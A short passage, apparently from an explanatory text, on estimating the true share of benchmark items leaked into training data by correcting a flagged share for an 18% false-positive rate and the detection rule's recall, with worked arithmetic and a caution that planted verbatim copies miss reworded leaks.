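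The 36 false positives change the meaning of the 25% flagged share. They put the false-positive rate at 18%, so most of the flags are probably accidental. With that rate, a reader can estimate the true share of leaked items:

leaked share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Recall is at most 1, so the leaked share is at least 0.07 ÷ 0.82, or about 8.5%. If the auditor also plants known copies in the data and the rule finds 90% of them, the estimate becomes 0.07 ÷ 0.72, or 9.7%, close to the true 10%. That estimate covers only leaks in the same form as the planted copies, so planting word-for-word copies doesn't show how many reworded ones the rule misses.
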